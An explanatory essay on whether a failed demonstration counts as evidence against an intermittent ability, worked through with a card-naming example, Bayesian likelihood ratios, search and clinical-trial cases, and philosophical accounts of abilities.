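# Whether a Failed Demonstration Is Evidence That an Intermittent Ability Does Not Exist

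## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An intermittent ability is one that, if real, works on some attempts and not on others. Claims to such abilities are awkward to test because the claimant has said in advance that some attempts will fail. Suppose a woman says she can sometimes name a card that another person draws, out of her sight, from a full deck of 52. She names the right card when the ability works and otherwise guesses, with a 1 in 52 chance of being right. Someone asks her to demonstrate the ability once, and she names the wrong card.

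Two reactions to this are reasonable, but they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer presumably still had the ability to make it, and one wrong card seems to settle just as little about a woman who only ever said "sometimes". But a claimant who fails every time anyone is watching looks exactly like someone without the ability. If a single failure were no evidence at all, it would be hard to see how a long run of failures could be evidence.

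The question also arises when developers test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because a system may fail a test for something it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI models, repeats the observation that models which fail without tools or other help often succeed under better test conditions. A developer who takes such a failure as proof of inability may release a system that has the dangerous capability.

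### Four questions

People who argue over the wrong card are often arguing about different things. At least four questions are in play:

1. Does the failure lower the probability that she has the ability at all?
2. If it does, by how much?
3. Does it justify disbelief, meaning the view that she probably lacks the ability?
4. Does it justify acting as if the ability were absent?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A sceptic may show that the wrong card is evidence against her ability and conclude that she has none. A believer may point out that one wrong card doesn't disprove the ability and conclude that it isn't evidence at all.

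The statistician Richard Royall drew a similar division in 1997. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) paraphrases his three questions as what the data show, what one should believe after seeing them, and what one should do, and describes the questions as distinct but not entirely independent. The list above splits the first question in two, since a failure may lower the probability that the ability exists by an amount too small to matter.

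The philosopher Christopher Stephens argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) that looking for evidence of something and not finding it is, under plausible conditions, evidence that the thing is not there. He adds that the argument does not establish how strong that evidence is. It also does not settle what anyone should believe all things considered, because there may be plenty of other evidence on either side.

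### Prior, posterior and the likelihood ratio

The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability someone gives it before learning a result, and the posterior probability is the probability they give it after taking the result into account. In an example from Stephens, a card player glimpses a card and sees only that it is red. Her prior probability that it is the ace of hearts was 1 in 52, and her posterior is 1 in 26 because 26 of the cards are red. The glimpse is evidence that the card is the ace of hearts, although it is still very probably another card. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, evidence against it if it lowers that probability, and no evidence either way if it leaves the probability unchanged.

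Failing to find something works in the same way. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, describe a person who thinks the house keys may be on the bookshelf, looks there, and sees only books. Suppose he first thought the keys were equally likely to be on the shelf or elsewhere in the house, and that he has a 90% chance of spotting them if they are on the shelf. Imagine 200 such searches. In 100 of them the keys are on the shelf, and he finds them 90 times and overlooks them 10 times. In the other 100 the keys are elsewhere, and he finds nothing every time. He therefore finds nothing in 110 searches, and the keys are on the shelf in only 10 of those. His posterior probability for the shelf should be 10 in 110, or about 9%, down from 50%.

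Odds make the sum shorter. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1/5 is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if it is false. For the empty shelf it is 0.1 divided by 1, or one tenth. Bayes' theorem, the rule that connects prior and posterior probabilities, then takes a simple form:

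posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 1 by one tenth gives odds of 1 to 10. That is a probability of 1 in 11, the same 9% as before.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, more heavily the closer it is to zero. If our searcher had only glanced at the shelf in a dark hallway, with a 20% chance of seeing the keys if they were there, the ratio would be 0.8 and his probability that they were there would fall only from 50% to about 44%. He could truthfully say "I looked and they weren't there" after either search. Downey gives an extreme example in *Absence of Evidence*. People have explored most of the world's land, so Downey puts the chance that they would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Finding none is then 1% probable if unicorns exist and certain if they do not, so the ratio is 0.01,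 or 100 to 1 against unicorns.

Search teams use this arithmetic. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they worked out where to look for an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Two years of searching had failed to locate the wreck. They spread 75,000 points over the area where it might lie and gave each point an equal share of the probability. For each failed search, they estimated the chance that it would have detected a wreck at each point. They multiplied the point's share by the chance of a miss, then rescaled all the shares to sum to 1 again. They put the chance of detection at 90% for the sonar sweeps of the sea floor, so a point inside a swept area kept a tenth of its weight relative to points outside.

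Stone and colleagues applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but their estimate of the chance of detection was wrong. For 31 days in 2009, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. The team judged that the sensors had a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within range, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. After allowing for the likelihood that two beacons mounted close together would survive or fail together, they put the chance of hearing at least one at 77%. Points within range of the ships' tracks therefore kept 23% of their weight. When searchers found the wreck in April 2011, it lay in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. If both beacons were dead, as now seems likely, the ships would have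 heard nothing wherever the wreck lay, and the correct likelihood ratio for the silence was 1 instead of 0.23. The team had doubts about the beacons and had drawn a second map on the assumption that they had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map.

### The card test in numbers

The wrong card is a null result, meaning that someone tested for something and did not find it. It matters that someone tested because, as Stephens notes, if nobody has checked whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of evidence of them is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe. Somebody did check the woman's claim, and three quantities describe how good the check was.

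- The manifestation rate, r, is the share of attempts on which the ability, if real, works.
- The detection probability, d, is the chance that she passes this particular test if the ability is real. It corresponds to the 90% for the bookshelf and the 77% for the beacons.
- The false-pass probability, f, is the chance that she passes without the ability, through luck, cues or trickery. For the bookshelf it was zero, since nobody finds keys that are not there.

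In the card test f is 1/52, or about 1.9%, provided that the deck is well shuffled, the cards carry no marks, and nobody is signalling to her. The detection probability is a little higher than r, because she can also be right by luck on an attempt when the ability does not work:

d = r + (1 − r)/52

This formula assumes that the ability works as often in front of an examiner as it does at her kitchen table. She may well deny that, but the assumption is the natural place to start, because we cannot calculate the probability of any result from her claim without a value of r for the test itself.

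If she has the ability, she names a wrong card when the ability does not work and her guess also misses, which has probability (1 − r) × 51/52. If she lacks the ability, she is always guessing, so the probability of a wrong card is 51/52. The likelihood ratio of a wrong card is the first probability divided by the second, or 1 − r. The table gives the result for four rates, assuming a prior probability of 50%.

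| Manifestation rate (r) | Detection probability (d) | Likelihood ratio of one wrong card | Posterior probability of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.99 | 49.7% |

All four rates are fair readings of "sometimes". The failure counts heavily against a woman who claims to succeed nine times in ten, but barely at all against one who claims to succeed once in a hundred. We therefore can't say how much it counts against her until she, or somebody on her behalf, states a rate. An observer who is unsure of the rate has to spread the prior across several versions of the claim, and the wrong card will count more against the versions with high success rates than against those with low ones.

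### From evidence to belief and action

Suppose everyone agrees that the ability, if real, works half the time, so that a wrong card halves the odds that it exists. An observer who began at 50% is now at 33%. A friend who has watched her name cards for years, and began at 99%, is now at about 98%. A stranger who began at 1 in 1,000 is now at about 1 in 2,000. All three agree on the strength of the evidence, but the stranger disbelieves and the friend believes because they already did before she named this card. Only someone who started near the middle could say that the failure had led them to disbelieve, and even then their conclusion would depend partly on their prior.

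In a more extreme case, strong evidence for a hypothesis can leave it very improbable. Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, give the example of a chest X-ray for tuberculosis. The X-ray is positive for about 73% of people who have the disease and just under 3% of people who do not, a likelihood ratio of nearly 26. They count a ratio of 8 or more as reasonably strong evidence. But they put the prevalence of the disease at only 9.3 in 100,000, and at that rate only 239 of every 100,000 positive X-rays come from someone who has it. A patient with a positive result therefore has strong evidence of tuberculosis but very probably does not have it. These are consistent because the likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change the probability that she has the disease, while the posterior probability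 also depends on how probable the disease was before the test.

What someone should do depends on the stakes as well as the probability that the ability is real. Suppose a casino manager puts that probability at 1%. If the woman is genuine, an evening at the tables will cost the casino $50,000, while turning her away costs $100 in lost business. The expected loss from letting her play is 1% of $50,000, or $500, so the manager should turn her away even though he thinks it very likely that she can do nothing unusual. The friend who is 98% sure of her would still be foolish to bet his house at even money on the next card, because even a real ability with a success rate of one half fails on about every other draw.

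## Why a failure counts against the ability whenever a success would have counted for it

If the woman had named the right card, her friends would have counted it as evidence of her ability. They therefore have to count the wrong card as evidence against it, because an ability that makes a right answer more likely also makes a wrong answer less likely.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Her chance of passing the test is d if she has the ability and f if she does not. A pass is evidence for the ability when d is larger than f. Her chance of failing is 1 − d with the ability and 1 − f without it, and if d is larger than f, then 1 − d must be smaller than 1 − f. The likelihood ratio of a failure is

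(1 − d) / (1 − f)

This ratio is therefore below 1, so a failure counts against the ability. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) calls this the "risk principle", that an experiment that might support a hypothesis must also risk counting against it.

The argument does not require d to be large. An ability that works once in a thousand attempts still makes the right card slightly more likely than guessing does, so a wrong card still counts against it, though only by a factor of 0.999. There are two exceptions. If d equals f, neither result is evidence about the ability. And if someone's prior is exactly 0 or 1, no result will change it.

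### One card in numbers

Suppose the ability, if real, works on 30% of attempts, and an observer gives it a prior probability of 10%. By the formula for d, a woman with the ability names the right card 31.3% of the time, and a woman without it does so 1.9% of the time. A right card therefore favours the ability by 16.3 to 1. A wrong card has a likelihood ratio of 1 − r, or 0.7, so it counts against the ability by 1/0.7, or about 1.43 to 1.

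Imagine that 10,000 women make this claim, that 1,000 of them really have the ability, and that each names one card.

| | Right card | Wrong card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 313 | 687 | 1,000 |
| Lacks the ability | 173 | 8,827 | 9,000 |
| Total | 486 | 9,514 | 10,000 |
| Share who have the ability | 64% | 7.2% | 10% |

A success would raise the observer's probability from 10% to 64%, while a failure lowers it only to 7.2%. This looks lopsided, as if the test were rigged in her favour. But the observer expects a success less than 5% of the time, since the ability is probably not real and often wouldn't work if it were. Weighting each posterior by the chance of reaching it gives

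(4.87% × 64.4%) + (95.13% × 7.22%) = 3.1% + 6.9% = 10%

which is where the observer began.

The two posteriors always average back to the prior in this way. The first product is the probability that she has the ability and passes, and the second is the probability that she has it and fails. She must either pass or fail, so the two add up to the probability that she has the ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky names this rule in the title of his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences. The rule gives a second proof that failure is evidence. An average lies between the numbers it averages, so if the posterior after a success is above the prior, the posterior after a failure must be below it.

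The rule also means that a believer can't consistently count successes for the ability without counting failures against it. Suppose a friend says that a right card would raise her confidence from 10% to 64%, but a wrong one would leave it at 10%. Before the draw, she then expects her confidence afterward to be 12.6% on average. If she expects that, she has no reason to be at 10% now. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a test might raise or lower your confidence, but nobody can design one that they should expect to raise it on average.

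People have broken this rule with terrible results. Yudkowsky's example is the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned women for witchcraft. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches try to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Spee had been confessor to many of the condemned and had seen courts infer guilt from opposite facts. Someone who attended a single trial would have seen only one inference from each pair, and might have found it plausible.

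In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky discusses a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were waiting for a chosen moment. A secret network of saboteurs might wait, so the lack of sabotage was compatible with Warren's theory. But it was more probable if there was no network, so it was evidence against his theory. If the lack of sabotage had supported his theory, an outbreak of sabotage would have been evidence that no saboteurs existed. Claimants who say that their abilities avoid observation raise a similar difficulty, which "Explaining a failure away" discusses.

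### Missing fossils

Proving that a failure is evidence does not show how strong that evidence is. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this question in 2009 with an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists want to know whether two living species share an ancestor, so an expedition digs for fossils of a form intermediate between them.

Sober's calculation needs two quantities. If the species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, an intermediate form must have existed. If they have separate ancestors, one might have existed anyway, with probability q. Given that the form did exist, the expedition has a probability a of finding a fossil of it, and Sober takes a to be the same under both hypotheses. The chance of a find is then a with common ancestry and qa with separate ancestry. A find favours common ancestry by a/qa, which is 1/q. Coming home with nothing favours separate ancestry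 by

(1 − qa) / (1 − a)

The table shows both for q = 0.1.

| Chance of finding a fossil if the form existed (a) | A find favours common ancestry by | No find favours separate ancestry by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 to 1 | 1.009 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 99% | 10 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

A find is equally strong evidence in every row because a cancels out, so once a fossil has been found, it doesn't matter how lucky the expedition was to find it. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends almost entirely on a. Fossils rarely form and palaeontologists find few of them, so real searches for a particular species usually belong near the top of the table, where a gap in the record is very weak evidence. For example, palaeontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous because they had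 found no later fossils, but in 1938 someone caught a live one near South Africa.

The bottom row shows that a success is not always stronger evidence than a failure. In Sober's example, a find outweighs a failure to find only when a is below 1/(1 + q). In any pass-or-fail test where d is larger than f, a pass outweighs a failure only when d + f is less than 1. In the card test, a success therefore outweighs a failure unless the woman claims to be right more than about 98% of the time. Someone who claims to succeed "sometimes" is claiming a much lower rate.

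### Where the inference fails

Before anyone analysed the inference with probabilities, philosophers treated it as a question of logic. An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, and many people count it as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, holds that it is sometimes respectable. As Stephens sets it out, Walton's respectable version runs:

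1. I don't have any evidence that p.
2. If p were true, I would have evidence that p.
3. Therefore p is false.

This argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the second premise. A man who sees no tracks in the fresh snow around his cabin can conclude that no bear has walked there, because a bear would have left tracks. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* presents the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when someone can draw this kind of conclusion. The person has to rely on a source with good "coverage", meaning that for most claims of the relevant kind, they get evidence of the claim if and only if it is true.

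The second premise is false for the card test, because even if the woman can do what she says, she will name the wrong card about 69% of the time. Walton's argument therefore doesn't apply to her.

Stephens replaces the second premise with three conditions that allow for probability:

- The person is not already certain that the hypothesis is true.
- The evidence sought is genuine evidence, meaning that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
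- The person takes into account everything else they know.

The second condition requires that d exceed f, and the argument depends mostly on it. The third matters because background knowledge can cause the second to fail. Suppose the man at the cabin has a friend staying with him who likes to cover up bear tracks and never misses any. The man will then see unbroken snow whether or not a bear has visited, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he can learn nothing about bears from the snow. If both of Flight 447's beacons were dead, their silence was uninformative for the same reason. A card test would have this defect if the examiner were determined to expose the woman and recorded a miss whatever she said.

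Such a defect makes the failure worthless as evidence only if it is complete. If the friend missed one set of tracks in five, clear snow would still be weak evidence that there was no bear, like the glance at the bookshelf in a dark hallway.

The result must also be described in full, because "she failed" may cover several different results, some of which can favour her. Suppose she said before the draw that she names the exact card on 30% of attempts, gets the suit right but the card wrong on another 30%, and guesses on the rest. If the card is the king of hearts and she says the queen of hearts, that kind of miss has a probability of 39% if her claim is true and 23% if she is only guessing. The ratio of the two is 1.7, so the miss supports her claim. If she names a spade, the ratio is 0.4 and the miss counts against her. An examiner who records only "wrong card" combines both kinds of miss,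 which gives a ratio of 0.71 and still counts against her. The proof therefore applies to failure as a whole, though some kinds of failure can support her claim.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

All this contradicts the well-known saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used it in June 2002 after United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded that there was no intelligent life on other planets because nobody had found any.

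The saying is much older than either of them. The philosopher Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), traces it to a dispute about boulders. Most geologists in the 1890s thought that glaciers had carried rocks from elsewhere into parts of England, but Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them over as anchors. If a great glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front edge? Thomas Sheppard replied in *The Glacialists' Magazine* in 1895 that someone had already identified a possible moraine, and that the lack of one would not rule out an ice sheet. He quoted the saying and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

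Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that the sea would have left several kinds of traces in countless places, and that geologists had found hardly any. Brewer takes this to show that the saying came with an unstated exception for evidence that one would strongly expect to find. A letter-writer had already explained this distinction to a Mr Fowler in the *Live Stock Journal* in 1891. O'Toole (2014) quotes the letter in *completing "absence of evidence..."*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

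Taken literally, the saying is false whenever someone has run a test that a real ability would have made easier to pass. Sensible people still repeat it, and they may mean something true by it.

People who say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence may mean that nobody has looked, and then they are right, as with a drug that nobody has checked for side effects. Strevens gives the example of an expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields, and remarks that nobody would dispute the saying if this were all it meant. This reading doesn't help the woman, because she was tested when she named a card in front of an examiner.

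Sober favours a more interesting reading, that they mean the evidence is too weak to bother with. If the woman claims to succeed once in a hundred attempts, a wrong card lowers the observer's confidence from 10% to 9.9%, and it would be pedantic to insist on the difference. Strevens objects that this reading contradicts the saying's words. *Rough Jottings on Absence of Evidence* (2016), a blog essay, defends Sober by arguing that people who say there is "no evidence" for something usually mean that there is none worth considering. That seems right about how people talk, but it makes the saying true only when d is small or barely above f, so anyone who relies on the saying has to show that the test was a poor one. The saying is also true only of single failures, since many negligible pieces of evidence can add up to considerable evidence, as "What repeated failures show, and why their timing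 matters" explains.

#### Trials that were too small

Doctors and statisticians often have a more technical error in mind. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) complained that researchers often called a clinical trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments, as though it had shown that the treatments were equally good. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatments are really equally good.

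How strongly a non-significant result counts against a difference between treatments depends on the trial's power, which is the chance of a significant result if a difference of a stated size is real. Power is the d of a clinical trial, and f is about 5%. Failing to reach significance in a trial with 90% power has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, so it counts against a difference of that size by about 9.5 to 1. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had a power of only 5%. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. Their chance of a significant result was about the same whether the difference was real or not, so the ratio was about 1 and non-significance alone was not evidence either way. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference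 of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

Errors of this kind can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland report that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack had found a significant benefit. When other researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize this benefit because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

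The warning has not had much effect. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined 50 trials without a significant main result that four leading medical journals published between 2017 and 2020. In 28 of the summaries, the researchers concluded that the treatments did not differ. In only one did they acknowledge uncertainty. One trial compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure, and the researchers had hoped it would let patients exercise for 30 seconds longer. They measured an improvement of 16.6 seconds, with a plausible range from 8.9 seconds worse to 42 seconds better. They wrote in the summary that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than a placebo would, although the range included the improvement they had hoped for.

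Altman and Bland are right about all of this, and it is consistent with the proof, because a trial with hardly any power is a case where d is close to f. A negative result from a large trial is evidence of absence, and the same journals would be wrong to dismiss it by quoting the saying.

#### Evidence that everyone can agree on

Strevens's reading is closer to the saying's words. He distinguishes having some reason to believe a hypothesis from having objective evidence for it. He calls evidence objective to the extent that people agree on the likelihoods behind it, and he suggests that scientists want this kind of evidence. On his reading, a failed search gives each scientist a reason to doubt the hypothesis, but it does not give them objective evidence they can share.

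The fossil table illustrates Strevens's point. Two biologists may disagree widely about a, because it depends on where the animals lived, how they died, and how well the expedition dug. If they agree on q, they can still agree that a find is worth 10 to 1, because a cancels. When the expedition finds nothing, a doesn't cancel, so one biologist may think the failure is worth 1.009 to 1 and the other that it is worth 9 to 1. They agree about the direction of the evidence, but Strevens argues that this is useless to them without some agreement about its size. They can't tell whether the form never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

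This is a problem for card tests, because people who argue about psychic abilities rarely agree on r. It also affects a single success. A right card favors the ability by 16 to 1 if the ability works 30% of the time, but by only 1.5 to 1 if it works 1% of the time. To get Strevens's contrast, an examiner would need a test that is almost impossible to pass by luck, such as naming a 20-digit number sealed in an envelope. A success would then persuade nearly everyone, whatever rate they had in mind, while how much a failure counted would still depend on r.

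But Strevens seems to ask for more agreement than scientists need. Biologists who can't agree on a may still agree that it is at least 50%, and therefore that finding nothing counts by at least 1.9 to 1 against existence. The woman and her examiner can do better by settling on a rate before she begins. If she accepts that 30% is fair, both must accept that a wrong card counts by 1.43 to 1 against an ability of that strength. Strevens says he is interpreting the saying, not defending it. He admits that, on his reading, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence against something's existence unless the searchers had looked everywhere, and he calls this a rather extreme doctrine.

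#### Advice about what to do next

The saying may also work as advice not to stop an inquiry merely because it has found nothing yet, which is how *Rough Jottings on Absence of Evidence* suggests we read it. The essay describes someone who searches a city for a dog for two minutes, doesn't find one, and concludes that the city has no dogs. The advice is good, and it is compatible with everything above, because two minutes without finding a dog is evidence that there are none, but evidence too slight to justify ending the search.

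Brewer has a similar concern for inquiry but gives nearly the opposite advice. His example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Some kinds of rock seem to form only where one plate slides under another, and apart from a few doubtful cases, geologists find them only in the last billion years or so of the record. Some infer that the plates were not moving just before then, while others think the older rocks formed and were later destroyed. Evidence from so long ago is never very likely to survive, so on the usual account its absence should count for little. Brewer argues that geologists should treat it as evidence of absence anyway, because doing so leads them to productive questions, such as whether erosion removed the rocks, whether a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or whether the plates moved without forming these rocks at all.

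These good questions give geologists a reason to act, but no reason to think that the plates were still. Tuzet (2015), writing about legal argument, distinguishes uses of absent evidence that bear on what is true from practical uses that bear only on what people should treat as true. A court that acquits for lack of evidence is making a practical use of it. So is Brewer when he says that scientists should act as if the hypothesis were true in order to test the assumptions around it. He replies that ordinary probability is no different, since it measures how far someone is prepared to act as if a claim is true. But probabilities describe the bets that a person would accept in order to win them, and a geologist could find an assumption fruitful yet refuse to bet on it except at very long odds.

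The geologist Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses most closely, argues in the ordinary way. Stern points out that erosion should affect different kinds of rock differently, yet their abundances rise and fall together, which suggests that erosion did not destroy most of them. He also argues that other traces of moving plates survive from an earlier period, so traces from the time between should have survived as well. Brewer notes that some unknown catastrophe could defeat either argument. With both arguments, Stern is trying to show that geologists would probably have found the rocks if the rocks had formed, meaning that d is high.

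Brewer is right that a failure can be worth investigating even when it is weak evidence. After a wrong card, an examiner might ask whether the woman was tired, or whether anybody had kept an honest count of her successes at home. The answers could change the estimate of d, and therefore how strongly the failure counts against the ability. But the examiner can ask these questions while still thinking there is a 7.2% chance that the ability is real, and doesn't have to act as if it were absent.

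## How an ability can be real and still fail to appear

A woman who has just named the wrong card can still say, without contradicting herself, that she is able to name hidden cards. Whether we should believe her depends partly on what an ability is, which philosophers have found hard to define. Many started from the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1912. It holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this gets most everyday cases roughly right. If we tried, most of us would raise an arm but would not lift a truck.

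If the analysis were correct, naming one card wrong would prove that the woman lacked the ability at that moment. She tried to name the card and didn't, so it is false that she would have named it if she tried. An ability could still come and go between attempts, but nobody could have an ability, try to use it, and fail.

Austin (1956) attacked this idea in a footnote to *Ifs and Cans*. He imagines that he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if conditions had been better, since he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. He adds that further experiments might confirm that he could have made that putt, presumably if he put the ball back and holed it again and again.

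Austin considers the objection that something must have caused the miss, and that whatever it was made him unable to hole the ball. He answers that this belief comes from modern science and doesn't fit the older beliefs built into the word "can", according to which a human ability is liable to fail now and then for no reason. Someone weighing evidence doesn't need to settle this. Even if a slight tremor in the wrist causes every miss, an observer who can't detect the tremor can still estimate how often it spoils a putt, and the manifestation rate r reflects that frequency whatever its cause.

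Other philosophers explain the miss by interference. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, retells Austin's story with a gust of wind that carries the ball off line. She compares the golfer to a fragile glass packed in bubble wrap. Philosophers call this "masking", because the wrapping would keep the glass from breaking if someone struck it but does not remove its fragility. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe someone who can do handstands, though not when drunk or on a shaky boat. "Finking" refers to cases in which the test itself would remove the property, as with a crystal glass that would turn to steel just before the blow landed. Some claimants describe their abilities in much this way, and the section "Explaining a failure away" discusses them.

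If wind makes Vetter's golfer miss, an examiner can wait for it to drop and repeat the test. Austin's golfer misses even though nothing interferes, so the examiner can only ask for more putts.

### General and specific ability

Defenders of the conditional analysis reply to Austin by distinguishing two kinds of ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who illustrates the distinction with his own golf. Mele hasn't played for years but is able to golf. He is not able to golf just now, because he is in his office, which is too small to hold a golf course. He keeps the general ability wherever he goes, but he lacks the specific ability, which would require him to be in a position to play here and now.

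The defender can then say that the conditional analysis was only ever about specific abilities. The golfer who misses a short putt lacked the specific ability to make that putt, but he keeps his general ability to make putts like it. This answers the golfer case but creates another problem. Vetter and Jaster describe someone who tries to pick up a coin and lets it slip. The defender has to say that this person was unable to pick up the coin, and would have to say the same of every fumble, however easy the task.

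Specific abilities also seem to come in degrees. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) describes two pianists who are equally good in general, one of whom has drunk too much coffee this morning. The shaky pianist can still play a difficult piece here and now, but not as well as the other, so she has the specific ability to a lower degree. In the same way, a person might have a 95% chance of picking up a coin in her situation and still drop it.

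The distinction matters to the card test because people who argue over a wrong card may be arguing about different abilities. The failure bears most directly on whether the woman could name a card in that room, on that afternoon, in front of that examiner. It bears on her general ability only to the extent that this ability, if she has it, would have worked under those conditions.

### How often she has to succeed

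Jaster's own account replaces "would succeed if she tried" with a proportion, which she calls the "modal success rate". On this account, someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant situations, actual or merely possible, in which she intends to do it. A darts player can therefore miss the bull's eye on some attempts and still have the ability to hit it.

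The definition doesn't specify which situations are relevant or what proportion is high enough. Jaster thinks both vary with context. To judge a pianist's general ability, we include situations in which she is rested and calm, but to judge what she can do this morning, we include only situations in which she has had the coffee. If someone needs a car moved across an empty parking lot, a beginner who has driven once or twice can truthfully say that he can drive, but he can't truthfully say so if the car has to be moved across a crowded city.

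Jaster's proportion counts every success, including the lucky ones, so in the card test it corresponds to d, the chance of passing if the ability is real, and not to r. A woman with no ability still names the right card in 1 of every 52 situations. How low can a success rate fall before we should call it luck rather than an ability?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny gives the example of a hopeless darts player who may hit the bull once in his life by luck, but can't do it again because he doesn't have the ability. Suppose that darts thrown at random hit the bull once in 700 throws on average. Someone who throws 700 darts with no skill has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once, so we should expect about one hit in a lifetime of bad darts.

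An ability doesn't require a high success rate. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in his record time of 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. Kenny thinks that in exceptional cases one performance may be enough to establish an ability, such as when a man pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. In another of Kenny's examples, someone with a pack of cards has the ability to pick a card that is either red or black, but not the ability to pick a red card on request. If the cards are face down, half of his attempts to pick a red card will still succeed, a far higher rate than Bolt's.

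No fixed success rate separates an ability from luck. The rate has to be compared with the false-pass probability f, which is how often someone without the ability would get the same result. Anyone can pick a red card half the time, but nobody runs 100 metres in 9.58 seconds or pushes a wheelbarrow across Niagara Falls on a tightrope by luck. The closer the success rate d is to f, the less the ability differs from luck. For naming a hidden card, f is 1.9%, so if a woman were reliably right on 3% of draws, her results would need an explanation.

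What counts as an "ability" depends on who is asking. If a woman names hidden cards correctly 3% of the time, a friend who wanted help at a card table would say that she can't do it, while a physicist would be astonished that she could do it at all. The low standard is the right one for disputes about such claims, since they are usually about whether the ability exists at all. But a claimant can't switch standards. If she advertises that she can name hidden cards, most listeners will take her to mean much more than 3%. Jaster quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. The typist is claiming that she normally succeeds when she tries, not that she once managed it by a fluke.

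The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities, which John Maier and Sophie Kikkert revised in April 2025, now includes Mele's distinction between simple and intentional abilities. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, since he did roll it, but he lacked the intentional ability because he had no control over the result. A lucky guess at a card is also a simple ability. The revised entry reports that, on some recent accounts, a success counts as under a person's control only if she succeeds reliably enough across similar possible situations. It also adds a distinction between local abilities, which someone can exercise only in a narrow range of circumstances, and global ones, which work almost anywhere.

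### Four claims about when the ability works

An ability that works "sometimes" might work at random on each attempt, in spells, only under a condition that the claimant names, or whenever nothing blocks it. The table gives an example of each pattern for the card test, with the likelihood ratio of one wrong card and how that card changes the probability for an observer who initially gave the ability a 10% chance of being real.

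| What the woman claims | Likelihood ratio of one wrong card | Posterior probability of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| It works on 30% of draws, at random | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| It works on 90% of draws on good days, and one day in three is good | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| It works on 90% of draws, but only if her sister draws the card: sister draws | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| The same claim: a stranger draws | 1.00 | 10% |
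| It works on 90% of draws unless something blocks it, and there is an even chance that something does | 0.55 | 5.8% |

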